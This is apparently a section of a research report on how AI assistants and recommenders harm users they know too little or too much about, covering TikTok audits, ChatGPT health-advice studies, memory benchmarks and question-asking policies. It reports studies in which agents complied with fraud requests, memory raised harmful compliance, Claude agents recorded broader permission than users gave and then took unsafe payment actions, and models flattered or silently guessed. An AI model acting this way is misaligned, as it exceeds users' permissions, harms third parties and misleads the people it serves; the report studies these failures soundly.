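| Within 5 minutes | Videos about sadness or disillusionment, on all three accounts |
| 15–20 minutes | Almost only videos related to mental health, up to half of them sad or depressive |
| Within 45 minutes | Videos expressing suicidal thoughts, on two accounts |
| Under 3 hours | Videos expressing suicidal thoughts, on all three |
| Third or fourth hour | References to suicide methods, on both girls' accounts |

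To check this on more accounts, researchers at Northeastern University copied parts of one account's viewing history to ten automated accounts and collected what TikTok recommended next. For comparison, they ran two accounts that watched only harmless videos. When 4.9% of the videos watched were sad or depressive, almost 13% of the new recommendations were too. When the share watched was 7.6%, the share recommended was 16%. TikTok's recommendations responded less strongly to videos about self-harm.

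Amnesty doesn't present this behaviour as typical, and few teenagers would skip everything cheerful for hours. It also calls 12 accounts a small sample. But a real user would give the system more information by liking, saving and following. One of the Northeastern researchers said the results might be milder in English, because TikTok may spend more on moderating English content.

TikTok didn't respond to Amnesty before publication. The company later said the experiment ignored how real people use the app and "was designed to reach a predetermined result", according to Northeastern University's *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds*. TikTok also said that it removes nine in ten rule-breaking videos before anyone sees them, and that 95% of what the automated accounts were shown had nothing to do with self-harm.

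The first objection is partly valid, since the audits can't show how many teenagers have such a feed. The 95% figure is a weaker defence because it is an average, and Amnesty's complaint is about individual videos that a 13-year-old should never get. If the other 5% did concern self-harm, a child who scrolled through 200 videos would see about ten of them.

These harms also differ from the early mistakes in the rest of this section. The sad videos in the first five minutes may count as cold-start errors, because they came before the accounts had shown any preference. After that, the feed got worse as the system learned more. The system was probably getting better at predicting what the accounts would watch, and by that standard its regret was falling.

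The audits use fake accounts, so they measure what an account is shown but not how it affects a child. Amnesty relies for that on interviews with young people and bereaved parents, and on cases such as that of Molly Russell, a British girl who died at 14. A coroner found that social media had contributed to her death. About 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts she viewed in her last six months concerned suicide, depression or self-harm. Such cases show that the harm can be as serious as any in a medical trial, but not how often it happens, because nobody followed all the children who opened an account.

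## How much harm do current assistants cause by not knowing the user?

Nobody has followed every new user of an AI assistant either, but for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their entire chat histories. These contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Of these, 15,555 were about health, and they came from 754 of the users.

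An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored each health answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The score reflected how likely the answer was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be, and how well the answer guarded against it. The researchers gave each conversation the score of its worst answer and called it high-risk if that score was 3 or lower.

| Country | Median health conversations per user | High-risk conversations | Users with at least one |
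|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 6 | 20.6% | 51.6% |
| India | 4 | 21.5% | 58.3% |
| Brazil | 7 | 22.3% | 58.5% |
| Pakistan | 5 | 26.3% | 61.7% |

Most conversations scored well, with a median of 6 in every country. The risk depended mainly on the subject. Only 8–12% of conversations about general health information were high-risk, compared with 40–48% of those about managing a particular condition. In one conversation, ChatGPT offered to plan a severely malnourished user's calories without suggesting a doctor. In another, it listed only harmless causes for chest pain during exertion.

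The donors were crowdworkers, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly young men, so these are not national rates.

### One conversation in five, but most users

Across the four countries, about 22% of health conversations were high-risk, but about 57% of users who had any health conversations had at least one that was high-risk. Both figures come from the same scores. The first is a violation rate, with the limit set at a score of 3. The second depends only on each user's worst conversation, so it can't fall as the same users ask more questions. If each conversation had an independent 22% chance of being high-risk, a user's chance of having at least one high-risk conversation after n conversations would be 1 − 0.78^n.

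| Health conversations | Chance of at least one high-risk conversation | Chance of at least one false alarm, if the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 71% | 23% |
| 10 | 92% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |

The median user had five health conversations, which corresponds to 71% in the table. The observed figure is only 57% because people who asked only a few times lower it a lot, while heavy users are already near 100% and can't raise it much. Bad answers may also be concentrated among people who ask riskier questions.

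Someone who expects to consult ChatGPT for years has more reason to care about the second figure. But that figure is a poor way to compare two assistants. If people use one twice as much, it will look worse even if every answer is equally safe, and an assistant that drives people away after one bad answer will look better. Counting only each user's first five conversations would remove most of this distortion. The score of a single conversation has the same problem, because a longer conversation contains more answers that could be the worst.

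The judge's mistakes also accumulate, as the last column shows. A false-alarm rate of 5% would barely change the share of high-risk conversations, but it would wrongly flag almost two thirds of users who had 20 safe conversations. Nobody knows the actual rate. One of the researchers read the 128 high-risk conversations in a sample and found a concrete fault in each. This is reassuring, but it is one person's view of conversations the judge had already flagged. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), an AI judge agreed exactly with experts on 77% of 30 answers about adolescent mental health. With so few answers, the true rate of agreement could be between about 59% and 88%.

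### Facts the user had already disclosed

In the first round of scoring, the judge saw only the conversation. For the second, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used another AI model to collect lasting facts about each user's health and circumstances from everything the user had written in earlier conversations. They then gave these facts to the same judge and asked whether each answer was safe for that person.

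They could do this for 5,657 conversations from 427 users, a group that was riskier than the full set to begin with. The share of high-risk conversations rose from 29% to 45%, and by 13 to 17 percentage points in each of the four countries. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe became high-risk. In one, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises to a user who risked a hernia because of past surgery on the small intestine. In another, it encouraged someone to grow closer to a relative who had abused them in childhood.

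The share of high-risk conversations rose most for fitness advice, which had been among the safest subjects. It rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, to more than half.

The average score fell by only 0.69 points out of 7. Most conversations scored the same or higher, but 12–15% lost three points or more.

The size of the increase is somewhat uncertain, partly because the instructions for the second round allowed the judge to take off an extra point when a user was vulnerable. The researchers reply that the separate ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards, which had no such rule, also shifted toward greater risk. That addresses the extra point, but a judge that has to look for vulnerabilities will probably find some anyway. A useful check would be to give the judge another user's profile and see how far the scores fall.

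The researchers built each profile only from what the user had disclosed before the conversation, so the extra risk comes from facts she had already typed into ChatGPT. In the high-risk cases they examined, the necessary information was usually in the user's chat history, sometimes in the same conversation. ChatGPT used it to adapt its tone and content but did not add a warning or a referral to a doctor.

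Part of the problem is therefore that assistants fail to use what they know about the user. Not all of this was the model's failure, since it may not have been able to see a given fact in the user's history. The histories start in 2022, but OpenAI only introduced memory across chats in April 2025, according to *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026).

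The second round also leaves out most of the cold start. A user's first conversation has no earlier disclosures to compare it with, so the researchers had to exclude it. The woman who asks about blood pressure on her first day would not be in this analysis, and if she never learned of her kidney disease, she would count as safe for as long as she used ChatGPT. Researchers could estimate the harm from knowing too little by scoring early answers against everything the user disclosed later.

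### What a stranger's question leaves out

An earlier experiment with invented users is closer to the cold start. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that almost anyone might ask, without telling the models who was asking. People with professional experience in these fields had written profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, such as someone with a chronic illness, heavy debts and little support. An AI judge then scored the same answers with and without seeing each profile.

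When rated without a user profile, the answers scored about 5 out of 7, or "safe". For users with low vulnerability, the same answers scored 5 to 6, so the rating without a profile was, if anything, too strict. For highly vulnerable users, they scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Medium vulnerability lowered the score to about 4 for health advice but hardly changed it for financial advice.

Users often say something about themselves, so the researchers added one, three or five of 14 possible facts from the profile to each question. One version used the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention, and another used the facts that professionals considered most relevant. For highly vulnerable users, disclosure raised the score from 3 to almost 4, still about one point below the score without a profile.

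It made no significant difference who chose the facts. For health questions, the two lists of five had 4.5 facts in common on average, so users seem to know quite well which facts matter. The remaining gap could be because the other nine facts mattered too, or because the models underused the five they had. The experiment can't show which, because the judge always saw the whole profile.

These numbers depend on the judge's scores, which Kempermann and colleagues did not check against experts. They warn against relying on the exact size of the gap. They also asked participants what they would disclose, not what they had disclosed, and did not test assistants with memory. Other benchmarks give similar results. For example, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a 2025 test by In and colleagues in which 20 leading models failed safety standards for specific users far more often than general benchmarks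 suggest.

Such tests measure the gap without closing it, which an assistant might do by asking for the missing facts.

### Why known facts go unused

An assistant that stores facts about the user still has to find the relevant ones. Many systems search the store for entries that resemble the new question and show only those to the model. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du et al., 2026) gives the example of a user with a tree-nut allergy who asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but the word "macaron" doesn't resemble "tree-nut allergy", so the search doesn't retrieve the allergy. The model can identify almond flour as an ingredient, but not that this user is allergic to it.

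The researchers tested six memory systems on 125 such questions. When asked directly about the stored fact, the systems recalled it up to 100% of the time. When they had to apply it without a reminder, none got more than 14.4% of the questions right. The same model got 84% right when the researchers gave it the fact. A simple profile that was always visible to the model brought the figure to 68.8%.

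The 14.4% figure comes from hard cases, because the researchers had discarded questions that resembled the stored fact. The salt advice could be such a case, because a question about table salt and blood pressure need not resemble a note about dialysis. If the woman asked the assistant whether it remembers her kidney problems, it might correctly say yes, and she might wrongly conclude that its advice takes them into account.

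Assistants can also lose facts they have stored, because some systems compress long conversations to save space. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026), users mentioned a safety-critical fact, such as a drug allergy, in passing among 30 rounds of reminders and shopping lists. None of the compression methods kept the allergy when the question about it came only after compression. The paper used artificial conversations designed to diagnose the fault, not to estimate how common it is.

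Another test, *MedMemoryBench* (2026), used the histories of only five patients. One memory system, Letta, correctly answered 60 of 87 questions in which a patient's history affected what was safe.

Disabled users describe the same failure in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026). One had told an assistant about their muscular dystrophy while planning a diet. When they later said they didn't feel good, it suggested getting up and taking a walk. Five interviewees said an assistant had ignored a physical limitation they had told it about, though interviews can't measure how often this happens.

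### The first task of a session

If assistants caused harm mainly because they didn't know the user, we would expect the most harm at the start. One recent result looks like direct evidence of this. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) tested seven open-weight models as agents, which can take actions such as sending e-mails or moving money. Each agent received 400 harmful requests, involving, for example, fraud or unauthorized access. Before each one, the agent completed between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a balance or listing files. The table shows how often the agents avoided the harmful action.

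| Model | No earlier tasks | 5 earlier tasks | 20 earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

All seven models were least safe on the first task, but they can't have become safer by learning about the user. The researchers drew the ordinary tasks at random from a pool with no safety-related content, and the later request was harmful whoever made it. When they kept the tasks but replaced the agent's replies with unrelated random text, Llama-3.3-70B's safety rose even more, from 24% to 80%. Even blank messages raised it to 57%, although they lowered Qwen3-30B's from 60% to 50%.

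Sun and colleagues suggest that a run of ordinary tasks puts the model into the role of a careful agent. They recommend giving an agent five to ten routine tasks before any risky request. Whatever the explanation, this cold start comes from a new session rather than a new user, so someone who has used the assistant for three years would face it again in every new session.

The people at risk also differ, since the victim of a fraud is usually not the user who requested it. The researchers tested fairly small open-weight models, so the gap may be smaller or absent in leading commercial models.

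### How memory can add to the harm

Knowing a user better can also make an assistant less safe. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave five models the same harmful requests with and without memories of a user's ordinary life. The memories were true and harmless, but every model complied more often when it had them. GPT-4o complied with 14.5% of the requests without memory and 25–29% with it, depending on which of five memory systems it used. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 9% to 21–31%. Across the five models, the relative increases ranged from 16% to 244%.

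The researchers attribute the effect to memories that can suggest an innocent reason for a dangerous request. If the assistant knows that a user likes hiking, it may interpret a question about starting a destructive fire as one about campfires. The effect was strongest when the memories and the request concerned similar subjects.

Newer models have a related weakness. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues had users ask an agent to stop checking with them during small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The agent wrote notes for future sessions, and in one it wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The researchers then gave the agent simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing where a large payment goes.

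Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action in under 1% of cases. With a note, Sonnet took it in 66–81% of cases and Opus in 35–58%. Of 599 notes, 93% recorded broader permission than the user had given. But careless notes were only part of the cause, because the full transcript of the chore also raised the rate to between 10% and 60%.

Memories of a user's feelings had similar effects. After users asked for kindness at a painful time, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of the errors in their mathematics, up from 22%. After other users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

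An assistant may do harm in a user's first weeks that appears only months later. For example, it can turn an offhand remark from the second day into a permanent rule. A measure that stopped at the end of the cold start would miss the consequences.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports still higher failure rates. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% on tests of whether memories distorted answers on unrelated subjects, and 97% on tests of whether the model gave in to the user's stored beliefs. But the researchers had searched for combinations of memory and question that make models fail, so these rates show that the weakness is widespread but don't measure how often ordinary users encounter it.

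### Long conversations and long use

A single conversation can also become less safe as it goes on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, found that the models were worst at detecting a crisis in the phase when a conversation deepens, not at its start.

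OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory responses after an update. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company puts reliability in longer conversations at over 95%.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the rates behind these improvements. The notes cover only those dangers, so they would not help the woman with kidney disease.

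Some of the worst reported harm seems to follow long use. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports of damage to mental health that people linked to chatbots, about half of them from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians found signs of delusions in 102 reports, and four described a death by suicide. Among the reports that included how long the person had used the chatbot, the median was 12 months. Symptoms had lasted a median of four months, which suggests that many people did not fall ill in their first weeks of use.

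But the reports came through a support group's website from people who wanted to report harm. Nobody verified them, and the researchers warn that the reports can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. People harmed in their first week may also be less likely to blame the chatbot.

A controlled experiment gives no clear answer either. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) reports that Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks and found no significant effect from the assignment. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but that may be because lonely or distressed people use it more.

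### What a record of harm over time would need

None of these studies measures how harm changes as an assistant gets to know a user. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Long-term Measurements* that safety research mostly evaluates interactions at a single point in time, and they call for data on the same people over long periods. We therefore don't know whether most of the harm happens while the assistant is still learning about a new user.

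The donated histories have dates, so one could compare each person's first conversations with later ones, but the model also changed over that time. In all four countries, the high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through to GPT-5.1. Among 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, the share was 19% with GPT-5 and 28% with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria, but on few conversations. If the high-risk share rises over a person's history, the cause could be a newer model or a change in what they ask, rather than ChatGPT knowing them better.

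Scoring each answer against only what the user had disclosed by then would create another false trend. As she disclosed more, the judge would have more reasons to call an answer unsafe, so later answers could look worse even if they were as good as the early ones. Using her full profile for every answer would avoid this, as long as it left out illnesses she developed after the answer was given.

Even if plotted perfectly, these scores would only show how risky the answers were. Nobody checked whether the user with the surgical history did the exercises or got a hernia. The scores also don't compare an answer with what the user would have done without it. Someone far from a clinic might otherwise get no advice at all, so even a high-risk answer could leave them better off. In other cases, ChatGPT may have kept someone from seeing a doctor, and the harm would be greater than the answer alone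 suggests.

To find out, researchers would have to enrol people when they first open an account and later ask them what they did and how they fared. The donated histories can't replace this, because they came only from people who were still using ChatGPT.

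## Do asking first and cautious defaults reduce the harm, and by which measure?

An assistant can ask a new user a question before answering, or it can stick to answers that are safe for almost anyone. Both methods prevent some early mistakes, but both also have drawbacks for the user. Whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends on how we measure harm.

### When a question is worth asking

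Suppose a question does the user 0.5 points of harm in time and annoyance. With probability p, she has a condition she hasn't mentioned, and the usual answer would then do her 40 points of harm. Asking prevents that harm. To minimize expected total harm, the assistant should ask when 40p is more than 0.5, or p is above 1.25%. To minimize the worst possible harm, it should ask whenever p is above zero. Under a constraint on risk, it should ask until p falls below the tolerated level, however much time and annoyance the questions cause.

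The rules differ more when there are several things to ask about. Suppose five conditions have probabilities of 3%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.1%, nobody has more than one of them, and each would cause a loss of 40.

| Rule | Questions | Remaining risk | Expected total loss | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 4.8% | 1.92 | 40 |
| Lowest total | 1 | 1.8% | 1.22 | 40.5 |
| Remaining risk below 1% | 2 | 0.8% | 1.32 | 41 |
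| Smallest worst loss | 5 | 0% | 2.50 | 2.5 |

The constraint gives a total 0.1 points above the lowest and cuts the remaining risk by more than half. The worst-case rule is worse for the user than never asking. With a longer list of conditions, it would ask her up to 79 questions, because the burden of the questions would match the danger only at the 80th.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) built the lowest-total rule into language models. The model lists what might be true of the user and gives each possibility a probability. It then writes a few candidate questions, predicts the answers, and works out what it would do after each answer and how well that would turn out. The value of a question is the expected result after hearing the answer minus the expected result of acting now. The model asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden of asking,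 and otherwise acts. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action. According to *Act or Clarify?* (2026), people decide in much the same way, asking when their best action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve with full information.

A common alternative to the value rule is to keep asking until the model is confident enough. Dong and colleagues compared the two rules in a guessing game where a correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis 10. In one medical case, the model reached 90% confidence after nine questions, but its diagnosis was wrong. Under the value rule, it asked 13 questions and got the diagnosis right. The value rule also stopped the questions earlier when the model was guessing animals. With one of the two models tested, the value rule led to 78% correct diagnoses with about eight questions each, compared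 with 65% with six or seven questions under the 90% rule.

This method weighs severity, but only between tasks. Every wrong diagnosis scores zero, so missing appendicitis counts the same as missing constipation. The method also depends on the model's own probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found less reliable for diagnosis than for animals. When the penalty for asking was high, at 0.2 points per question, one model using the value rule did worse than if it had never asked.

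### Asking before, correcting afterwards

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) presents PAHF, a system that combines questions before an action with corrections afterwards. When a user asks for her favourite drink, the agent checks its notes about her. If they don't help, it asks which drink she prefers, saves the answer and brings the drink. If she then says that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, it revises the note.

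The researchers judge the agent by its cumulative personalization error, the number of requests on which it did anything other than the best thing for that user. This is a count of violations with the limit set at zero, not cumulative regret as the name suggests, so assistant C would again beat A and B despite its loss of 40. Bringing the wrong soft drink counts as much as bringing almonds to someone with a nut allergy.

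Liang and colleagues prove that the agent needs both kinds of feedback. Suppose a user makes T requests and her preferences change K times. An agent that never accepts corrections can go on making mistakes in proportion to T, because it doesn't notice that she has changed. If it updates its notes after the first mistake following each change, it makes at most about K mistakes. Now suppose that in a fraction γ of requests the agent can't tell what she wants. If it never asks, its mistakes grow in proportion to γT. If it asks k questions each time, and each question splits the remaining possibilities evenly among m answers, the total number of mistakes is about

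K + γT / m^k

The formula leaves out the burden of answering questions, so the table adds 0.5 points for each yes-or-no question. It covers 100 requests, of which 30 are unclear, and two changes of preference. It leaves out constants and assumes the agent has to ask again each time.

| Questions per unclear request | Mistakes | Total loss if a mistake costs 1 | Total loss if a mistake costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
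| 0 | 32 | 32 | 1,280 |
| 1 | 17 | 32 | 695 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 51 | 275 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 107 | 194 |

The theorem suggests about log T questions per unclear request (seven here) to keep the number of mistakes from growing with T. Asking seven questions is sensible if a mistake does 40 units of harm and absurd if it does 1, but an error count can't distinguish the two cases.

The researchers tested four agents on household tasks and online shopping, with language models playing most of the users' part. The agents learned each user's preferences, took a test without feedback, and then repeated both steps after the preferences had changed. The table shows how often the agents did what the user wanted in the tests.

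| Agent | Household, first test | Household, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask did worse after the change than the agent with no memory. It stopped asking once it had written a confident note, because it then detected nothing unclear.

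Letting agents ask questions as well as receive corrections improved their test results by no more than 3.4 percentage points. The main benefit came earlier, when agents that could ask made far fewer mistakes on their first attempts. A developer who tests an assistant only after it has finished learning would therefore see little reason to let it ask new users questions.

Corrections also work only for mistakes that the user notices and can recover from, so they would help with the wrong drink but not with a dangerous rise in potassium.

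### Questions about taste

Most research on asking new users questions is about what kind of answers they prefer. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that first uses complete profiles of earlier users to learn which preferences go together. It then asks a new user five questions, updates its estimate of her preferences after each reply, and infers the ones it didn't ask about. If she dislikes a conversational tone, for example, it infers that she may want formal definitions and asks about those next.

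The score runs from 0 for a generic answer to 100 for an answer written with the user's full profile. Averaged over four kinds of task, CAPE scored 80.8, against 68.5 for a much larger model trained by trial and error to ask questions. But a system that asked nothing and answered everyone according to the average user's preferences scored about 75.5. Five well-chosen questions added about five points to this good default, and the larger model's questions led to worse results than the default. Bose and colleagues also cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to find out a user's preferences made the answer fit worse than a generic one.

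CAPE maximizes the average fit, which by this report's measures means minimizing a total, and it doesn't weigh severity. One version picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the user's whole profile. This works well for tastes but poorly for rare dangers. A yes-or-no fact that is true of half of all users, such as a layout preference, carries one bit of uncertainty, while one that is true of 1%, such as kidney disease, carries only 0.08 bits. Choosing questions by uncertainty would therefore put layout before kidney disease. Yet if the wrong layout loses 0.2 points and missing the disease loses 40, the expected loss is 0.1 for layout and 0.4 for the disease. The test could not have revealed this problem, because it covered only preferences and the researchers had removed any that fewer than three users held.

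*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the user choose between answers instead of asking her questions. In each round, the system writes two answers. One is the best it can do with what it knows, and the other is chosen with a bonus for trying something it is unsure about. The user picks the one she prefers, and the system updates its estimate of her taste. The method comes from dueling bandits, in which the learner sees only which of two options won. Its theoretical support is a bound on cumulative regret that grows like √T, so it also aims for low total regret.

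Showing both answers weakens the usual objection to exploration, since the user never has to settle for the experimental one, but she does have to read two answers. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 rounds, and the peak came after 40 to 60. If we subtract 0.5 points for each second answer she reads, she loses 10 points over the first 20 rounds, and someone who makes only 20 requests hardly benefits.

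T-POP's score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649 when Qu and colleagues reversed 30% of the choices to imitate careless users. But those errors were random, and the system was learning whether a simulated user liked creative, wordy, concise or uplifting text. If most people with bad kidneys would choose the tastier diet, their errors would all favour the same option, and the system would learn to recommend the potassium salt.

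### Questions about danger

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) deals with harm more directly. Its PENGUIN benchmark has 14,000 scenarios, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic, in which someone in a difficult situation asks about health, money, relationships or the like. Each person has a profile of up to ten facts, such as age, emotional state and any history of self-harm. Six models scored an average of 4.00 out of 5 with the whole profile and 2.79 without it. Kempermann and colleagues found the same kind of gap.

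Wu and colleagues then built an agent, RAISE, that asks the user for some of these facts. For each of many sample requests, it searches in advance through possible orders of questions and stores the one that leads to the safest answers. When a real request arrives, it finds a similar sample and follows the order stored for it. After each reply, it decides whether it has enough information to answer safely.

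| Version | Average safety score | Questions per user |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 2.86 | 0 |
| Asks until it knows enough | 3.56 | 2.5 |
| Also follows a planned order | 3.77 | 2.7 |

RAISE asked fewer than three questions and achieved about three quarters of the gain from the whole profile. Most of that came from not answering too soon, and the planned order of questions added less. In CAPE, too, choosing questions adaptively instead of at random saved only about one question per user. The benefit ranged from 0.4 points for a small DeepSeek model to 1.4 for QwQ-32B.

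RAISE looks for the highest expected safety score within a limit on the number of questions. That limit protects the user's patience, not her health. The score only partly reflects severity, because it averages each answer's ratings for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the person's situation. A dangerous answer rated 1, 5 and 4 would average 3.3, above the borderline score of 3.

### Questions that assistants don't ask

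In these experiments, the researchers told the system to ask. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) found that current agents seldom ask without being told to. It tested seven leading agents on 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone, with the owner's history of 3,051 activities. Each task left out some details. The agents could find some of these in the history, such as the owner's usual restaurant, but only the owner could supply others, such as the number of guests.

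The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got only 47.7% of the tasks entirely right for this owner. No agent asked for more than about 44% of the details that only the owner knew. Sometimes an agent saw that a detail was missing and guessed it (a "silent guess"). One model often considered asking and then decided not to. Other times, an agent did not notice that there was a decision to make (a "silent default"). For example, one agent was asked to book a trip but given no dates, and it accepted the dates the app had filled in.

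When Ning and colleagues gave one model its owner's full history instead of none, the share of details it asked for that only the owner could provide fell from 34% to 21%. An assistant may therefore become less likely to ask the questions it still needs to ask as it gets to know someone.

The researchers also told two agents to clear up anything uncertain before starting. Claude Sonnet 5 then asked for 85% of the owner-only details instead of 26%, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60% to 42%. Over the 130 tasks, that works out to roughly 67 more necessary requests, 111 more unnecessary ones, and 19 more successes. If each request counts as 0.5 points of harm to the owner, the 178 extra requests add 89 points, so they were worth making if a failed task counts as more than about 5 points.

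The benchmark counts tasks, details and questions, but doesn't measure how much harm each failure causes. It gives a wrong dinner time the same weight as a payment sent to the wrong friend.

Sometimes the assistant should search its notes instead of asking. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) contains 3,249 requests that seem harmless until the assistant finds the right stored facts. In one, the user wants a seafood restaurant for an evening with a friend whose shellfish allergy is recorded in the notes. On average, about four of some 2,000 stored facts matter for each request. The benchmark also includes requests that really are harmless, so an assistant can't do well by refusing everything. However, it treats a needless refusal and a missed allergy as equally bad.

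### What questions cost the user

The calculations above give each question a penalty of 0.5 points, but the true figure varies a great deal. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that work on several tasks for one person, where each question uses up attention that another task may need. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) penalizes messages only when they exceed a certain number of words. That measure would give no penalty to "Have you ever harmed yourself?", a short question that could distress the user.

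Asking also reduces users' privacy. If an assistant asks about a condition whenever the user's probability of having it is above 1.25%, near that threshold 79 people reveal something about their health for every one who benefits. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that RAISE treats all questions as equally burdensome, although its list includes both age and self-harm. Dong and colleagues say that users should be able to decline a question. When a user declines, the assistant still has to choose an answer without that information.

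A warning can sometimes prevent the same harm as a question. "Don't use this salt if you have kidney disease" takes a moment to read and doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. Like a question, it works only for people who know they have the disease. But people stop reading warnings if every answer contains several.

Questions can also make the remaining mistakes more harmful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone got one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as installation within a week. Those who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty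 ones. They were especially likely to miss a fault in the part of the decision that a question had covered.

Suppose asking questions cuts an assistant's mistakes from 100 to 80, but the share that users miss rises from 50% to 65%. The number of mistakes that do damage then rises from 50 to 52. The experiment can't show whether this happens in practice, because Zheng and colleagues planted the same kinds of mistakes in both groups. But it does show that counting the assistant's mistakes isn't enough to measure the benefit of asking.

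### Caution for everybody

When questions can't reveal a danger, an assistant can give everybody an answer that is safe even for people at risk. Of 1,000 people with high blood pressure, about 210 have kidney disease and only 27 of those know it, according to the earlier estimate from CDC's figures. Suppose a vulnerable person loses 30 points from using the potassium salt, everyone loses 0.5 from being asked a question, and a healthy person loses 5 from being told only to eat less salt. Many of the 210 may have kidney disease too mild for the potassium salt to hurt them, so the table also shows the result if only 70 are vulnerable.

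| Policy | Total loss if 210 are vulnerable | Total loss if 70 are vulnerable | Worst loss | Losses above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the salt to everyone | 6,300 | 2,100 | 30 | 210 or 70 |
| Ask about kidney disease first | 5,990 | 2,420 | 30.5 | 183 or 61 |
| Recommend it to no one | 3,950 | 4,650 | 5 | 0 |

Whether all 210 are vulnerable or only 70, the cautious default has the lowest worst loss and the fewest violations. Its total loss is the lowest of any policy if all 210 are vulnerable, but the highest if only 70 are. The loss of 5 for healthy people may also be too low, because the substitutes may prevent cardiovascular deaths.

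Asking first reduces the harm only a little, because most people who have the disease don't know it and would answer no. It would help more if people with serious disease are more likely to know they have it, which they probably are. But if the risk of serious harm is capped at, say, 1%, a "no" would not lower the risk enough, whether or not they are.

A default can also vary with the estimated danger. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a guard that uses a person's chat history to score the risk of each request from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, it allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses but offers an alternative, or simply refuses. This works like a constraint with several limits, but the guard has almost no history to use when scoring a new user's requests.

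OpenAI uses a default of this kind for age. In January 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The estimate is based on the person's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when the person is active, and patterns of use over time. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, the person gets a version with stricter limits on content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and extreme dieting. An adult given this version by mistake can regain full access by submitting a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company.

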